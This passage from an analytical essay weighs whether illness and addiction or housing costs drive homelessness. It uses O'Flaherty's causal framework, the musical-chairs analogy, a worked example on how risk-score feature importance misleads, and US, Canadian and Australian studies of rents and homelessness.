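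Accuracy would not settle the matter. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* proves, for a simplified medical setting, that decisions based on an accurate model can leave patients worse off. For example, if doctors withhold treatment from patients with a poor forecast, those patients do badly and the forecast looks right. Housing agencies usually do the reverse and help the people with the worst forecasts, so this particular problem is less likely. But the paper's advice to judge a model by what happens to people after staff start using it, rather than by its predictive performance, still applies.

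### The case that illness and addiction are causes

Stephen Eide, of the Manhattan Institute, a conservative policy institute, and Michael Shellenberger, a journalist and campaigner, think that the critics explain away what anyone can see on the street. Eide wrote *Homelessness in America* and Shellenberger wrote *San Fransicko*. Their case, which Shellenberger puts more strongly, runs as follows:

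1. Severe mental illness and addiction are much more common among homeless people than in the general population.
2. These conditions help to cause homelessness, and are not only results of it.
3. Housing alone does not treat them.
4. Policies aimed at illness and addiction, including compulsory ones in Shellenberger's version, would therefore reduce homelessness as well as the conditions themselves.

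On this view, health records predict homelessness because they record some of its causes. Poverty is a less disputed cause, and Nooe and Patterson give it a central place. It also fits both individual and structural explanations, since a person's income is an individual factor while local wages and benefit levels are structural ones.

Someone can believe that illness is a cause of homelessness without supporting risk scores. Eide is wary of assessments that choose recipients to maximise a total, such as the reduction in homelessness, because they neglect fairness between applicants. The economist Brendan O'Flaherty agrees with him on this. *Frustrated Bus Robbers, Liberal Cat-Lovers, and Keynesian Dentists* (O'Flaherty 2022) reviews both men's books together with *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem* by Gregg Colburn and Clayton Page Aldern, and argues that all three reason badly about causes.

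### O'Flaherty on root causes

The bus robbers in O'Flaherty's title threatened drivers and took their fares in Newark, New Jersey, in the 1970s. The transit agency ended the robberies by welding lockboxes to the bus floors, so that drivers never touched the money. The robberies had countless causes, in the sense that removing any one would have prevented them. These included the use of cash, unarmed drivers and the bus service itself. O'Flaherty thinks it pointless to ask which was the root cause.

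He finds two narrower questions more useful. An explanatory cause is one whose changes, over a particular period or between particular places, match the changes in the outcome. A policy cause is one that somebody can alter, with acceptable drawbacks, to get the outcome they want. The missing lockboxes do not explain why robberies rose, because the buses had no lockboxes before the rise either, but they were an excellent policy cause. A factor can be one kind of cause without being the other, and much of the quarrel over homelessness comes from people answering different questions.

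O'Flaherty first asks whether illness and addiction are policy causes. The raw association with homelessness is real. He cites Caprara and colleagues (2022), who linked outreach records in Los Angeles to medical records and found that 17% of people living outdoors had been diagnosed with severe mental illness in the previous five years. That is well above the rate in the general population, but lower than quick observation on the street tends to suggest.

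For causation he relies on Journeys Home, an Australian survey that followed more than a thousand extremely disadvantaged people for about three years. McVicar, Moschion and van Ours used the survey to test whether people who used a substance were more likely than otherwise similar people to become homeless, and whether homeless people were more likely to start using one. The answer to both was almost always no. Alcohol was a partial exception, as it may have raised the risk of homelessness.

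In a later study, Moschion and van Ours tested new diagnoses of five psychiatric conditions. Depression made a move into precarious housing more likely, but none of the conditions led to homelessness as the United States defines it. Two studies of longer-term effects found that daily cannabis use by young men and depression in young people raised the risk of later homelessness. They found no such effect for other drugs, schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

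O'Flaherty compares the link between addiction and homelessness to the American finding that people who prefer cats to dogs tend to be politically liberal. Nobody supposes that either preference causes the other. Some of the same traits probably lead to both, and the same may be true of addiction and homelessness. He adds that in randomised trials housing programmes usually do not reduce illness or addiction, and that treatments that reduce only illness or addiction usually do not reduce homelessness.

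This is strong evidence against the simplest version of Shellenberger's position, but it shows less than O'Flaherty implies. Everyone in the Australian survey was already extremely disadvantaged. If someone lost a job, savings and family ties because of psychosis at 22, much of the damage was done before the survey began, and comparing that person with equally poor people misses it. A survey of this size would also record few new cases of schizophrenia in three years. The studies of illness in youth address part of this objection. Comparisons with the general population, like some that Nilsson and colleagues pooled, include homelessness that illness causes by making people poor, but they also reflect every other difference between the groups.

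O'Flaherty knows of no evidence that differences in illness or drug use explain why some American communities have more homelessness than others. He admits that the evidence against this idea is also weak, because surveys measure illness and drug use badly, which pushes correlations towards zero. Shellenberger's other explanation for homelessness in San Francisco is that ill and addicted people move there. But moves between cities cannot raise the national total, and only about 9% of people in American shelters had moved from another state in the past year.

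O'Flaherty also disputes Eide's account of psychiatric hospitals, which emptied in the decades before homelessness rose. He counts nursing homes, prisons and jails as well as psychiatric hospitals, and adjusts for population growth. He finds that the number of mentally ill Americans of working age in institutions rose from about 350,000 in 1975 to more than 400,000 in 1983, the same period in which homelessness first rose.

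O'Flaherty is closer to Colburn and Aldern, but he rejects their title and their description of housing as the root cause. He would restate their case as two claims. First, rents and related measures explain a lot of the variation in American homelessness since about 1975, which makes them a decent explanatory cause. Second, almost all the tools that have good evidence of reducing homelessness involve housing subsidies, which makes subsidies the best available policy cause. Neither claim rules out a future treatment that works without a subsidy. He mentions encouraging early results from cash grants in British Columbia, which would support the view that poverty is a policy cause.

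O'Flaherty thinks Eide is right to warn against overselling supportive housing. He estimates that 100 extra places reduce the number of people homeless on a given night by 10 to 20, because most of the people housed would not have spent every night on the street or in a shelter anyway. In At Home/Chez Soi, a large Canadian trial, people in the programme were homeless on 9% of days. People outside it were homeless on 24% of days and spent the rest in temporary housing, institutions or homes of their own. O'Flaherty still favours the approach because nothing else does much better. The same reasoning supports the model builders' case, since a place given to someone who would otherwise be homeless every night can prevent more homelessness than one given to someone who would soon have left the shelter. This holds only if a score can identify such people and the housing works for them.

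Eide's warning about incentives also applies to scoring. If shelter stays earn priority for housing, some people have a reason to enter a shelter or stay in one. O'Flaherty agrees that such effects exist and wants researchers to measure them. In one large American experiment, every 100 housing vouchers for families on or eligible for welfare reduced the number who experienced homelessness in a year by about nine. They also reduced employment by three or four jobs at first, and the number of multi-generational households by about 20.

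### Where the three positions part

Six questions divide the three groups, and evidence can bear on all of them:

1. **Can a model of individuals show causes?** Critics read the predictors as an implied theory of homelessness, and model builders deny that they are one. Eide and Shellenberger need some of them to be causes. The difficulty resembles musical chairs, where slow players lose but the number of chairs fixes how many players lose.
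2. **What sets the level of homelessness in a place?** The critics' strongest claim requires rents and vacancies to matter more than illness and addiction. Shellenberger's requires the reverse, at least in San Francisco.
3. **How accurate are the scores?** Model builders have given up any claim to explain homelessness, so their case depends on predicting it well.
4. **Whom does help benefit?** Ranking people by risk makes sense if those at highest risk gain most, or if an agency thinks that they deserve help first regardless.
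5. **Who gains and who loses rank?** A score moves some groups up the list and others down. Both the critics and Eide think that model builders have paid too little attention to whether the result is fair.
6. **What do governments do with the result?** Critics fear that officials will treat a shortage as a sorting problem, while officials in Allegheny County hope to use the scores as evidence of the shortage.

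## Why a model of individuals can miss a cause they all share

A risk score ranks people by how likely they are to become homeless, but the number of people who become homeless can depend on other things. The traits that distinguish one tenant from another within a city may have little to do with why that city has four times as much homelessness as another city.

### Musical chairs

In a 1990 editorial, quoted in Ishimatsu's *Musical Chairs and Housing Justice Part 1* (2026), Columbia University professor Elliot Sclar compared homelessness to musical chairs. The game has one chair fewer than players, so somebody must lose. The least agile players drop out early, and later on timing and luck matter more. Sclar complained that policy had left too many poor people competing for too few cheap homes.

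*A multilayered problem*, WORLD's sceptical review of Gregg Colburn and Clayton Page Aldern's book, describes their analogy of a game of musical chairs with ten players, nine chairs and one player on crutches. The player on crutches will almost certainly lose. The crutches explain why that player lost rather than another, but someone had to lose because there were too few chairs. A researcher who recorded only facts about the players would find that crutches predict losing very well, and would have no reason to record the number of chairs, which is the same for everyone.

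Colburn agrees that poverty, ill health and substance use raise a person's risk of homelessness (University of Washington, *UW professor's new book presents opportunity to rethink housing*, 2022). In *Homelessness Is a Housing Problem*, he and Aldern compare metropolitan areas instead of people because they want to explain why some places have so much more homelessness than others.

If ten people, one of them on crutches, play musical chairs with only five chairs, five lose, and at least four of those have no crutches. Margot Kushel (2024), who studies homelessness, similarly said in a lecture that the harsher the conditions, the fewer vulnerabilities it takes to become homeless. Individual predictors may therefore work less well where the housing shortage is worst, because more of the people who become homeless there have nothing unusual on their records.

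*Unofficial policy*, a study of homeless drug users in Hartford, Connecticut, accepts that drug use makes people less able to compete for scarce housing, but adds that official and unofficial rules on who can get housing and welfare subsidies may be one reason. If so, some of the extra risk that a model assigns to people with a drug record may come from those rules.

### Rose's sick individuals and sick populations

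The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made a more general version of this argument in his 1985 paper *Sick individuals and sick populations*. He separated the causes of cases (why this person fell ill) from the causes of incidence (why this population has so much of the illness). If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, he wrote, studies comparing individuals would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease. In one sense they would be right, since genes would largely determine which smokers fell ill, but to discover the effect of cigarettes they would have to look at a population that smoked less.

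Rose compared blood pressure in Kenyan nomads and London civil servants. Within each group, pressures varied by about the same proportion and probably for much the same reasons, mainly genetic ones. But the whole distribution was higher in London. A researcher could explain all the variation among the civil servants and still not know why high blood pressure was common among them and absent among the nomads.

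*Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on the paper, shows how the two questions lead to different policies. Comparing children within a village that has dirty water may show that those whose families boil it are healthier, which suggests advising families to boil water. Comparing villages suggests installing clean water pipes. Marmot also describes a study of British civil servants in which 95% of lung cancer deaths were among smokers. Age, smoking and job level together still explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in those deaths, because most smokers die of something else.

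Rose's argument only partly supports the critics of risk scores. It shows that a study of individuals can miss a cause they share, but not that treating individuals is useless, and Rose thought that protecting high-risk people was a reasonable stopgap. The musical chairs analogy goes further than Rose did, because it implies that helping one player only changes who loses. In a crowded housing market, someone who keeps an apartment may keep a neighbour out of it, whereas a smoker who avoids lung cancer does not pass it on to a neighbour.

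### Two cities with the same illness and different rents

Two hypothetical cities each have 10,000 poor renters, 2,000 of whom have a serious illness that makes them six times as likely to lose housing. The cities differ only in their rents.

| | Cheap city | Dear city |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people who lose housing | 60 of 2,000 (3%) | 240 of 2,000 (12%) |
| Other people who lose housing | 40 of 8,000 (0.5%) | 160 of 8,000 (2%) |
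| Total | 100 | 400 |

Suppose each city builds a model with illness as its only predictor. In the cheap city, 60% of the people who lose housing are ill, compared with 19.6% of those who keep it. For a yes-or-no predictor, with ties counting as half, the AUC is 0.5 plus half the gap between these shares, or 0.70. In the expensive city, the shares are 60% and 18.3%, and the AUC is 0.71. The models rank people about equally well in both cities. The local rent level can't help either model rank people, because it is the same for everyone in the city.

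Illness is equally common in both cities, so it explains none of the difference in how many people lose housing. Higher rent accounts for all 300 of the additional people who lose it in the more expensive city.

Now suppose that doctors find a cure and everyone who is ill in the dear city recovers. What happens to the 400 depends on something that the city's records do not contain:

| People who lose housing after the cure | If the number of homes is the limit | If illness is an independent cause |
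|---|---|---|
| Formerly ill | 80 | 40 |
| Others | 320 | 160 |
| Total | 400 | 200 |

Curing the illness in the expensive city would halve homelessness if illness adds to each person's risk independently, because the formerly ill would drop to the 2% risk that healthy people already had. But if the city has 400 homes too few, 400 people still go without. Everyone then has the same 4% risk, so the cure helps the people who were ill, but 160 others lose homes they would otherwise have kept.

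Data from the expensive city before the cure are consistent with both outcomes. The records show that 12% of ill people and 2% of people who aren't ill lose their housing, but not whether the 2% rate would stay the same if the cure helped ill people compete for the same homes.

Even if illness is an independent cause, homelessness cannot be divided into a share due to illness and a share due to rent. Of the 400 cases in the expensive city, curing the illness would prevent 200, and lowering rents to the cheap city's level would prevent 300. These add up to 500, more than the total, because both figures include the same 150 cases, which either change alone would prevent.

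### Feature importance and coefficients

Model builders often publish a chart of feature importance, which ranks a model's inputs by how much its predictions depend on them. One common method shuffles the values of one input among the people in the data and measures how much worse the predictions become. In either of the two cities, shuffling illness lowers the AUC from about 0.70 to 0.5, while shuffling rent changes nothing. The chart would therefore rank illness first and give rent zero importance in both cities, even though the cheap city has a quarter of the expensive city's homelessness.

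Combining the data from both cities only partly solves the problem. With all 20,000 people in one dataset, illness alone gives an AUC of 0.71, rent alone 0.65, and the two together 0.77, so illness still looks more important. But lowering rents in the expensive city to the cheap city's level would prevent 300 of the 500 cases, while curing everyone in both cities would prevent at most 250, and none if the number of homes is the limit in both. Feature importance measures how well an input sorts people, not how much changing the input would change the outcome.

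An input can also rank high only because of how offices keep their files, as the estimated ages of tenants did in Allegheny County.

Regression coefficients look more like causal effects than importance scores do, because they are in units of risk. In a simple linear regression, the coefficient for illness in the expensive city is 10 percentage points, the difference between a 12% risk with the illness and a 2% risk without it. In the cheap city it is 2.5 points. The illness is the same in both cities, so the difference comes from rent, which neither model includes.

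Reading the 10 points as the effect of a cure requires two assumptions. The first is that ill people do not differ in other ways that make them lose housing, such as having less money or fewer relatives nearby. If they do, correlation may be mistaken for causation, though better data can reduce this problem. The second is that one person's recovery leaves everyone else's risk unchanged, which statisticians call the assumption of no interference. Multiplying 10 points by 2,000 ill people gives the number of cases prevented, 200, only if this second assumption holds. It is false in a city where the number of homes limits how many people can be housed, and adding more facts about each person will not make it true.

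These problems weaken two of the positions in the dispute. A chart with psychiatric admissions at the top does not support Shellenberger's claim that illness drives homelessness in a city. The absence of rent from the chart also does not show that the model's builders think rent is unimportant, although critics sometimes read it that way. The builders correctly state that a predictor need not be a cause, but this disclaimer would be more useful if they printed it beside the chart.

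### O'Flaherty on the wrong person in the wrong place

O'Flaherty built a formal model of this idea because two groups of economists kept getting opposite results. His *"Causes" of Homelessness* (2002) lists nine studies that compared cities and three that compared individuals. Rent was statistically significant in eight of the nine city studies, and poverty in none of the eight that tested it. All three studies of individuals found that poverty, gender and mental health mattered, and none found that rent did. He writes that mental illness is rarely significant in the city studies, but his table shows a significant result in three of the five that included it.

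Studies of individuals and studies of cities disagree about the causes of homelessness partly because their samples vary in different ways. A sample of individuals varies a lot in personal traits but little in rents, while a sample of cities varies a lot in rents but little in personal traits. O'Flaherty accepts this but argues that the two kinds of study would disagree even with unlimited data.

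In his model, *m* is the number of people in a city who are at risk, because of poverty, illness or anything else about them. *H* is the shortfall of homes. People who are not at risk always find somewhere to live, if necessary by squeezing in with relatives. The number of homeless people, *h*, is then whichever of the two is smaller:

*h* = min(*H*, *m*)

Suppose a city has 2,000 people at risk of homelessness and is 400 homes short. Then 400 people are homeless, and each person at risk has a 20% chance of being one of them. If treatment cuts the number at risk to 1,000, 400 people are still homeless, and the chance for each person still at risk rises to 40%. Building 100 homes reduces homelessness by 100. But if only 300 people are at risk, all 300 are homeless, and successfully treating one more person reduces homelessness by one, while building one more home makes no difference.

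In a comparison of cities where the shortfall is smaller than the number of people at risk, housing will therefore explain all of the difference in homelessness and personal traits none of it. Most city studies found something close to this, so O'Flaherty concludes that the shortfall is smaller than the at-risk population in most American cities. This is plausible because far more Americans are severely mentally ill, addicted or extremely poor than are homeless. In a sample of individuals, most people are not at risk, and rents do not affect whether they become homeless, so the average effect of rent looks small even when the sample covers many cities.

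In *Wrong person and wrong place* (2004), O'Flaherty concludes that homelessness requires a combination of personal and market conditions. He advises researchers to study how the two interact, instead of putting both into a regression and letting them "fight it out for themselves".

In *Life Shocks and Homelessness* (2011), Curtis, Corman and colleagues tested how personal misfortune and expensive housing combine to cause homelessness. They studied an event that strikes families more or less at random, the birth of a child with a severe health condition such as Down syndrome. They followed 3,164 mothers in large American cities, most of them unmarried. Mothers whose babies had such conditions were otherwise much like the rest, which supports treating the event as random. Three years later, such a birth had raised the chance of homelessness by six percentage points, compared with an average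 rate of 3%, and the effect was greater in cities with expensive housing.

The study is good evidence that a personal misfortune can cause a particular family to become homeless, and that local housing costs affect how likely that is. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because only about 2% of the children, from roughly 60 families, had a severe condition. The study also could not show whether the total number of homeless families rose. If one family lost an apartment after a child's illness, another family may have moved into it.

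Australian evidence fits O'Flaherty's conjunction account less neatly. On that account, rents should matter most to the people at greatest personal risk. *Better understanding entries and exits from homelessness* (2016), published by AHURI, a national housing research institute, reports on a project that linked the Journeys Home survey to local rents and unemployment in 36 places. Higher rents raised the risk of becoming homeless, but mainly for people without heavy drinking, drug use or similar problems. People with those problems had a high risk wherever they lived. However, everyone in the survey was already in insecure housing, so perhaps all of them were at risk in O'Flaherty's sense and the worst-off could not have paid even a low rent.

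A later paper, *How do housing and labour markets affect individual homelessness?* (2018), found that personal characteristics and market conditions combined to raise risk only for certain groups. Indigenous Australians were no more likely than other vulnerable people to become homeless under the same market conditions, but tight housing markets and weak job markets raised their risk significantly.

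### Objections to musical chairs

The obvious objection is that a city's stock of homes is not fixed. Higher rents encourage building, and they also lead people to take smaller homes. O'Flaherty's 2002 paper has an appendix that allows for both. Rents rise until people at risk are indifferent between paying for a home and going without one. Solving his equations for the number of homeless people gives

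*H* = *n* − *s*/(8*c*²)

(The paper prints the two terms on the right in the opposite order, which would mean that building more homes increased homelessness.) Here *n* is the city's population, *s* measures how much housing owners supply at a given rent, and *c* measures how bearable life without a home is for people at risk, which depends on factors such as climate and shelters. The number of people at risk does not affect *H* as long as it is larger than *H*, so a flexible housing supply does not by itself make illness an independent cause. If *n* is 10,000 and *H* is 400, a 1% increase in *s* reduces *H* to 304, because *H* is a small difference between two large numbers.

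Ishimatsu, who works for a housing group in Silicon Valley, admires the musical chairs metaphor but complains that it makes the solution look too simple. In rich regions, the problem is often that more people are competing for housing, many of them with high incomes. New market-rate homes can take decades to become affordable to poor tenants, so he wants housing reserved for people with low incomes.

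Shared housing is a bigger problem for the musical chairs metaphor, because two people can live in one home. Works in Progress' *Why housing shortages cause homelessness* (2024) looks at poor, single Americans of working age who resemble homeless people but have somewhere to live. Only 39% are the sole adult in their household, and 33% live with their parents. Spare bedrooms are less common in expensive cities, and the essay argues that this is the main way high rents cause homelessness among people who could not afford an apartment anywhere. One example is Sherman, who lives in his childhood bedroom in suburban Ohio and is stable while he takes his medication.

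Sherman's case affects what we should expect from curing illness in the expensive city. If treatment lets a man stay in his parents' spare room, he takes no home from anyone else, so the number of homeless people falls by one. In that case, illness is an independent cause of homelessness. If treatment instead lets him compete for a cheap apartment, someone else may lose it. Both happen in a real city, so curing illness in the expensive city would probably leave between 200 and 400 people without housing. The closer the figure is to 200, the stronger the case for treatment as a way to reduce homelessness.

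Government policy can also change the count without any change in rents or health. Vermont offered free motel rooms to homeless people during the pandemic, and its homeless count more than doubled. Most of the newcomers had been living in places they liked less than a motel. In O'Flaherty's equation, this is a rise in *c*. Many of these people were better off, even though they added to the count. Treatment and support services may lower the count. In the Australian data, people diagnosed with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia were less likely than others in insecure housing to become homeless, and AHURI suggests that support agencies may be the reason.

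### Designs that could separate the explanations

Rent varies in data from many places, as Rose's argument requires. But finding higher rates in expensive cities is not enough to settle how curing illness would affect homelessness. That requires comparing places with similar rents and different amounts of illness. If illness is an independent cause, 500 people would lose housing in a second expensive city with 3,000 ill renters instead of 2,000, compared with 400 if the number of homes is the limit. That difference would be hard to detect if illness were measured poorly.

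Works in Progress notes that homeless counts exaggerate the difference in homelessness between cheap and expensive cities, because people who squat in abandoned houses in cities like Detroit rarely appear in the counts, while tents on a San Francisco pavement are hard to miss. Falvo and Jadidzadeh (2023), in *Economic and social factors associated with homelessness*, conclude that the studies they reviewed, many of which compare places, establish correlation but not causation.

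Following the same places over time removes differences that stay constant, such as climate, but it can still mislead. Many people credit new programmes for the fall in homelessness among American veterans after 2009. O'Flaherty points out that the huge Vietnam generation was passing 65 in those years, an age at which more benefits become available and homelessness is rare. He thinks this explains much of the fall, perhaps most of it. So a change in an individual factor, age, probably reduced the number of homeless veterans, but figures on veterans alone cannot show whether it also reduced total homelessness.

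An ordinary randomized trial would not settle this question, even though experiments are the best way to establish causes. Suppose researchers in the expensive city cure a randomly chosen half of the 2,000 ill renters, and an ill person remains six times as likely as a healthy one to lose housing. If illness is an independent cause, 2% of the treated group and 12% of the untreated group lose housing, and the city's total falls from 400 to 300. If the number of homes limits how many people can be housed, the figures are about 2.7% and 16%, and the total stays at 400. In both cases, treatment would appear to cut the risk by five-sixths. The gap in percentage points would be larger in the second case, because treated people would outcompete untreated people for homes.

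To tell the two apart, researchers would have to randomise whole communities and compare their total numbers of homeless people. They could also treat a different share of ill people in each community and check whether the untreated do worse where more of their neighbours get treatment. Housing First, which offers homeless people permanent housing without requiring treatment first, has been tested in several randomised trials of individuals, but O'Flaherty notes that nobody has run a community-wide trial of it.

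## Whether housing costs decide how much homelessness a place has

Researchers can't assign rents to cities at random, so they compare rents and homeless counts across places. Most American studies use HUD's point-in-time count, in which nearly 400 communities count homeless people in shelters and outdoors on one night each January. The shelter figures are fairly reliable, but the outdoor figures are much less so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the total is probably too low.

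### Comparing one place with another

Colburn and Aldern compared local homeless counts with possible explanations one at a time. Homelessness was higher where rents were high and where few rental homes were empty. It was not higher where mental illness, drug use or poverty was more common. Detroit, for example, is much poorer than Seattle but has far less homelessness per head. If poverty or illness determined how much homelessness a city has, cities with more of either should have more homelessness.

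Canadian cities are harder to compare because they define homelessness differently. Victoria's count, at its broadest, includes people without stable housing arranged for the next three years, while other cities leave out couch surfers and people in hospital or jail. Von Bergmann and Lauster (2025), in *Homelessness and Rents in Canada*, therefore counted only people in shelters or sleeping outdoors. They compared these counts with the rents of one-bedroom homes whose tenants had moved in within the past year. Rent control keeps older leases cheap, so recent rents better reflect what someone looking for a home would pay.

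The researchers found a strong correlation between rents and homelessness, slightly stronger for the cheapest tenth or quarter of rents than for the median. But the sample is small, and most of Ontario's homelessness counts took place in 2021, often during bad phases of the pandemic.

These comparisons are stronger evidence about rent than about the rival explanations. O'Flaherty's warning that surveys measure illness and drug use badly applies to them. The effect of poverty is hard to separate from that of rent because, as von Bergmann and Lauster point out, low rents often come from a weak local economy, which also leaves more people poor. Detroit's low rents may therefore hide any effect of its poverty on homelessness.

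The economist Maria Hanratty (2017) put several explanations into one model of American homeless counts from 2007 to 2014. Higher rents, a larger share of households renting and more poverty were each associated with more homelessness. Among places with similar rents, the poorer ones tended to have more homelessness, which supports the view that poverty is also a cause.

Another objection is that the correlation may arise because homeless people move to expensive cities. Migration could explain a little of the pattern, but not most of it. HUD's *Examining the Connection Between Housing Supply and Homelessness* cites evidence from California that most homeless people previously had housing in the same area.

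An article in Works in Progress argues that high rents cause homelessness mainly by leaving families without spare bedrooms. Canadian cities offer a test, because Calgary and Edmonton have many large homes while Vancouver and Montreal have many small apartments. Von Bergmann and Lauster found no clear link between spare bedrooms and homelessness across cities, and they think high rents mostly cause homelessness by pricing people out directly. They add that family conflict is among the reasons homeless people most often give for losing housing, and a spare room doesn't help someone who needs to leave the household. Because the comparison covers so few cities, it is only mild evidence against the spare-bedroom argument.

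### Following the same places over time

Following the same places for several years removes lasting differences between them, such as climate. The usual model is

log *H*ᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + β log *R*ᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here *H* is the homelessness rate in place *i* in year *t*, and *R* is the rent. The area effect, αᵢ, captures everything about a place that stays the same over time. The year effect, γₜ, captures everything that changes equally everywhere, such as a national recession. The error term, ε, is what remains unexplained. The number of interest is the elasticity, β, the percentage change in homelessness that goes with a 1% change in rent.

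Suppose rents rise by 20% in one city and 10% in another, while homelessness rises by 40% and 20%. Rents rose 10 percentage points more in the first city and homelessness rose 20 points more, so β is about 2. If rents had risen by 20% in both cities, β could not be estimated, because the year effect would absorb the whole rise in homelessness even if rents had caused it.

When Hanratty added area effects to her model, rent was the only factor still clearly linked to homelessness. Poverty mattered only in communities that guarantee shelter to people who ask for it, probably because a fixed number of shelter beds elsewhere limits how far the homeless count can rise with poverty. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC), a campaign group, reports that in a version of the model without community controls, a 10% higher median rent was associated with 9% more homelessness.

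GAO's *Homelessness* (2020) reached a similar figure with a different method. It followed the same communities from 2012 to 2018 and estimated that a $100 rise in median rent goes with about 9% more homelessness. A community with 16 homeless people per 10,000 residents would then have about 17.4. Where the median rent is $1,000, this is an elasticity of about 0.9. The estimate controls for other local factors, but GAO measured what each household pays, including people who share a home, so New York looks cheaper than it is.

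The link between rents and homelessness varies a lot around an average like this. Zillow, the property listings company, modelled 25 metropolitan areas and called the link particularly strong in Washington, D.C., and Seattle, though its figures imply elasticities of only about 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. In Houston and Tampa, rents rose from 2011 to 2016 while homelessness fell. In another analysis, Zillow found that homelessness starts to rise once typical rents pass 22% of income, and rises faster once they pass 32%. If that is right, the same rent increase adds little homelessness where rents are low relative to income and much more where they are already high, so no single elasticity fits both.

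*New Canadian research ties increasing homelessness to high rent and low vacancy* (Canadian Alliance to End Homelessness, 2026), the newest Canadian evidence, also examines change over time, covering 36 communities from 2018 to 2024. Homelessness tended to rise most where the cheapest rentals became more expensive and scarcer. In Hamilton, Ontario, rents for the cheapest units rose by 47%, their vacancy rate fell from 2.3% to 1.2%, and homelessness rose by 224%.

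The Alliance campaigns for more low-cost housing, and its announcement gives no measure of how closely rents and homelessness moved together. Its Hamilton example also suggests that something besides rent changed. With GAO's elasticity of 0.9, a 47% rent increase would correspond to about 41% more homelessness, and even an elasticity of 2.1 would give only 125%. Falling vacancies or changes in how the city counts homeless people could account for some of the remaining increase.

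### Whether lower rents would reverse the rise

In *Sticky Homelessness*, Yun (2025) compared American metropolitan areas where rents rose with those where they fell between 2011 and 2020. A 1% rise in rent was associated with a 1.7% to 2.1% rise in chronic homelessness, while a fall in rent was associated with almost no change. Yun attributes this to homelessness reducing people's later earning power, so that they can no longer afford rents they once could.

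The finding about rising rents is reasonably solid, but it does not fully hold up when Yun replaces the median rent with other points in the rent distribution. The estimates then become much less precise, which Yun plausibly blames on noisier data. The metropolitan homeless counts are also estimates, because HUD's communities do not follow metropolitan boundaries. Yun spreads each community's count over small census areas in proportion to population, then adds up the areas inside each metropolis. This probably assigns too many homeless people to suburbs and countryside, since they concentrate in city centres.

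The finding about falling rents is much less certain. Only 49 of the 765 observations had a fall in rent, yet the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is about a hundred times smaller for falls than for rises. Fewer observations normally mean more uncertainty, so the two standard errors may not be on the same scale. Yun's alternative method gives a very uncertain estimate for falls, as you would expect from so few observations, and cannot rule out a large effect. Whether homelessness is slow to fall when rents do is therefore still an open question, and it matters to governments that hope to reduce homelessness by building housing.

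### Using land-use rules to isolate the effect of rent

Following places over time does not remove causes that change along with rents. A technology boom, for instance, raises both rents and incomes, and may also draw in people who later become homeless. Maddock, Pena and Petach, in *Housing Affordability and Homelessness*, looked for rent differences that don't come from such causes. They compared American commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people live and work, using the Wharton index, a measure of how strictly local rules limit home building.

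The method, called instrumental variables, has two steps. Researchers first estimate how much higher rents are where the rules are stricter. They then estimate how much more homelessness those places have, and divide:

elasticity = difference in homelessness ÷ difference in rent

If strictly regulated zones have 10% higher rents and 20% more homelessness, the elasticity of homelessness with respect to rent is 2. The calculation excludes all other variation in rent, including any caused by a local boom.

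Maddock and colleagues' estimates range from 0.55 to 4.5, and the ones that use the index are much larger than the ordinary ones. A 10% rent increase would go with about 5% more homelessness at the bottom of this range and about 54% more at the top. The range supports the view that higher rents increase homelessness, but it is too wide to predict what a particular rent increase would do.

The weak point is the assumption that strict rules affect homelessness only through housing costs and are not more common in places that differ in other relevant ways. The data cannot fully test this. Strict rules are common in wealthy coastal areas with mild winters, and those areas may also treat people who sleep outdoors differently. If such differences account for half of the 20% gap in the example, the true elasticity is 1 and the method's estimate is twice that. The error is larger when the difference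 in rent is small, because the method divides by it.

Building rules can also cause harm that median rent does not capture. Von Bergmann and Lauster mention bans on rooming houses, which remove some of the cheapest places to live. Such bans are a housing cause of homelessness, so they support the critics' general case, but they would make the effect of rent itself look larger than it is.

A less troubling reason for the larger estimates is that ordinary comparisons probably understate the effect. Errors in rent data bias estimates towards zero, and prosperous places have high rents but fewer poor people. Both explanations may be partly right. Yun plans a similar test using local employment growth, but it will have the same kind of weakness because jobs affect homelessness directly as well as through rents.

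### British Columbia, where rents and homelessness did not move together

The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Pathways into Homelessness*, by Beauregard, Couture and colleagues (2026). They linked health, school, court and benefit records for the whole population of British Columbia, and also used them to predict who would become homeless. Their test of rents follows people born in 1986 or later who grew up in the province, month by month from 2018 to 2022, a period with 10,101 first entries into homelessness.

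The model estimates each person's monthly chance of a first entry from their own risk factors and the median one-bedroom rent in their area. It also has area and year effects like those in the American studies. The area effects account for Vancouver always being more expensive than Kamloops, and the year effects account for any rise in rents that the whole province shared. The estimated effect of rent therefore depends on whether entries rose faster in cities where rents rose faster.

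Higher local rent did not predict a higher risk of homelessness. A one-standard-deviation increase in rent, a typical-sized difference in the data, was associated with an 11% lower monthly risk. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be anything from about 24% lower to 4% higher. People with a long-standing substance use disorder had more than four times the risk of those without one.

Beauregard and colleagues then tried a simpler comparison that goes back further. They compared the growth in rents with the growth in the share of each city's residents who were on benefits and had no fixed address for at least three months in a row. All eight elasticities they estimated are negative, from −0.33 to −1.74, although chance could explain several of them. These results are far from the American ones, as the table shows.

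| Study | What it compares | Change in homelessness for 10% higher rent |
|---|---|---|
| NLIHC (Hanratty's model) | US communities, without community controls, 2007–2014 | 9% more |
| GAO | The same US communities over time, 2012–2018 | About 9% more, where the median rent is $1,000 |
| Yun | Chronic homelessness in US metropolitan areas, 2011–2020 | 18% to 22% more |
| Maddock and colleagues | US commuting zones, some estimates using land-use rules | 5% to 54% more |
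| Beauregard and colleagues | The same British Columbia cities over time | 3% to 15% less |

Higher rents are unlikely to reduce homelessness, so something else probably pushed it up fastest in the smaller cities and rural areas, where rents grew more slowly. Beauregard and colleagues say housing costs may still have contributed, through the rise in rents across the whole province or through other channels that a comparison of cities cannot isolate.

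The test might miss an effect for other reasons. People who cannot afford Vancouver may move to a cheaper town and become homeless there, which would raise homelessness where rent is lower. The rent survey includes sitting tenants, whose rents the province controls, so it may not closely track the price of a vacant apartment. The first test also allows for whether a person has recently gone on benefits. If a rent increase leads someone to claim benefits before losing their home, the model will attribute part of the effect of rent to the benefits claim.

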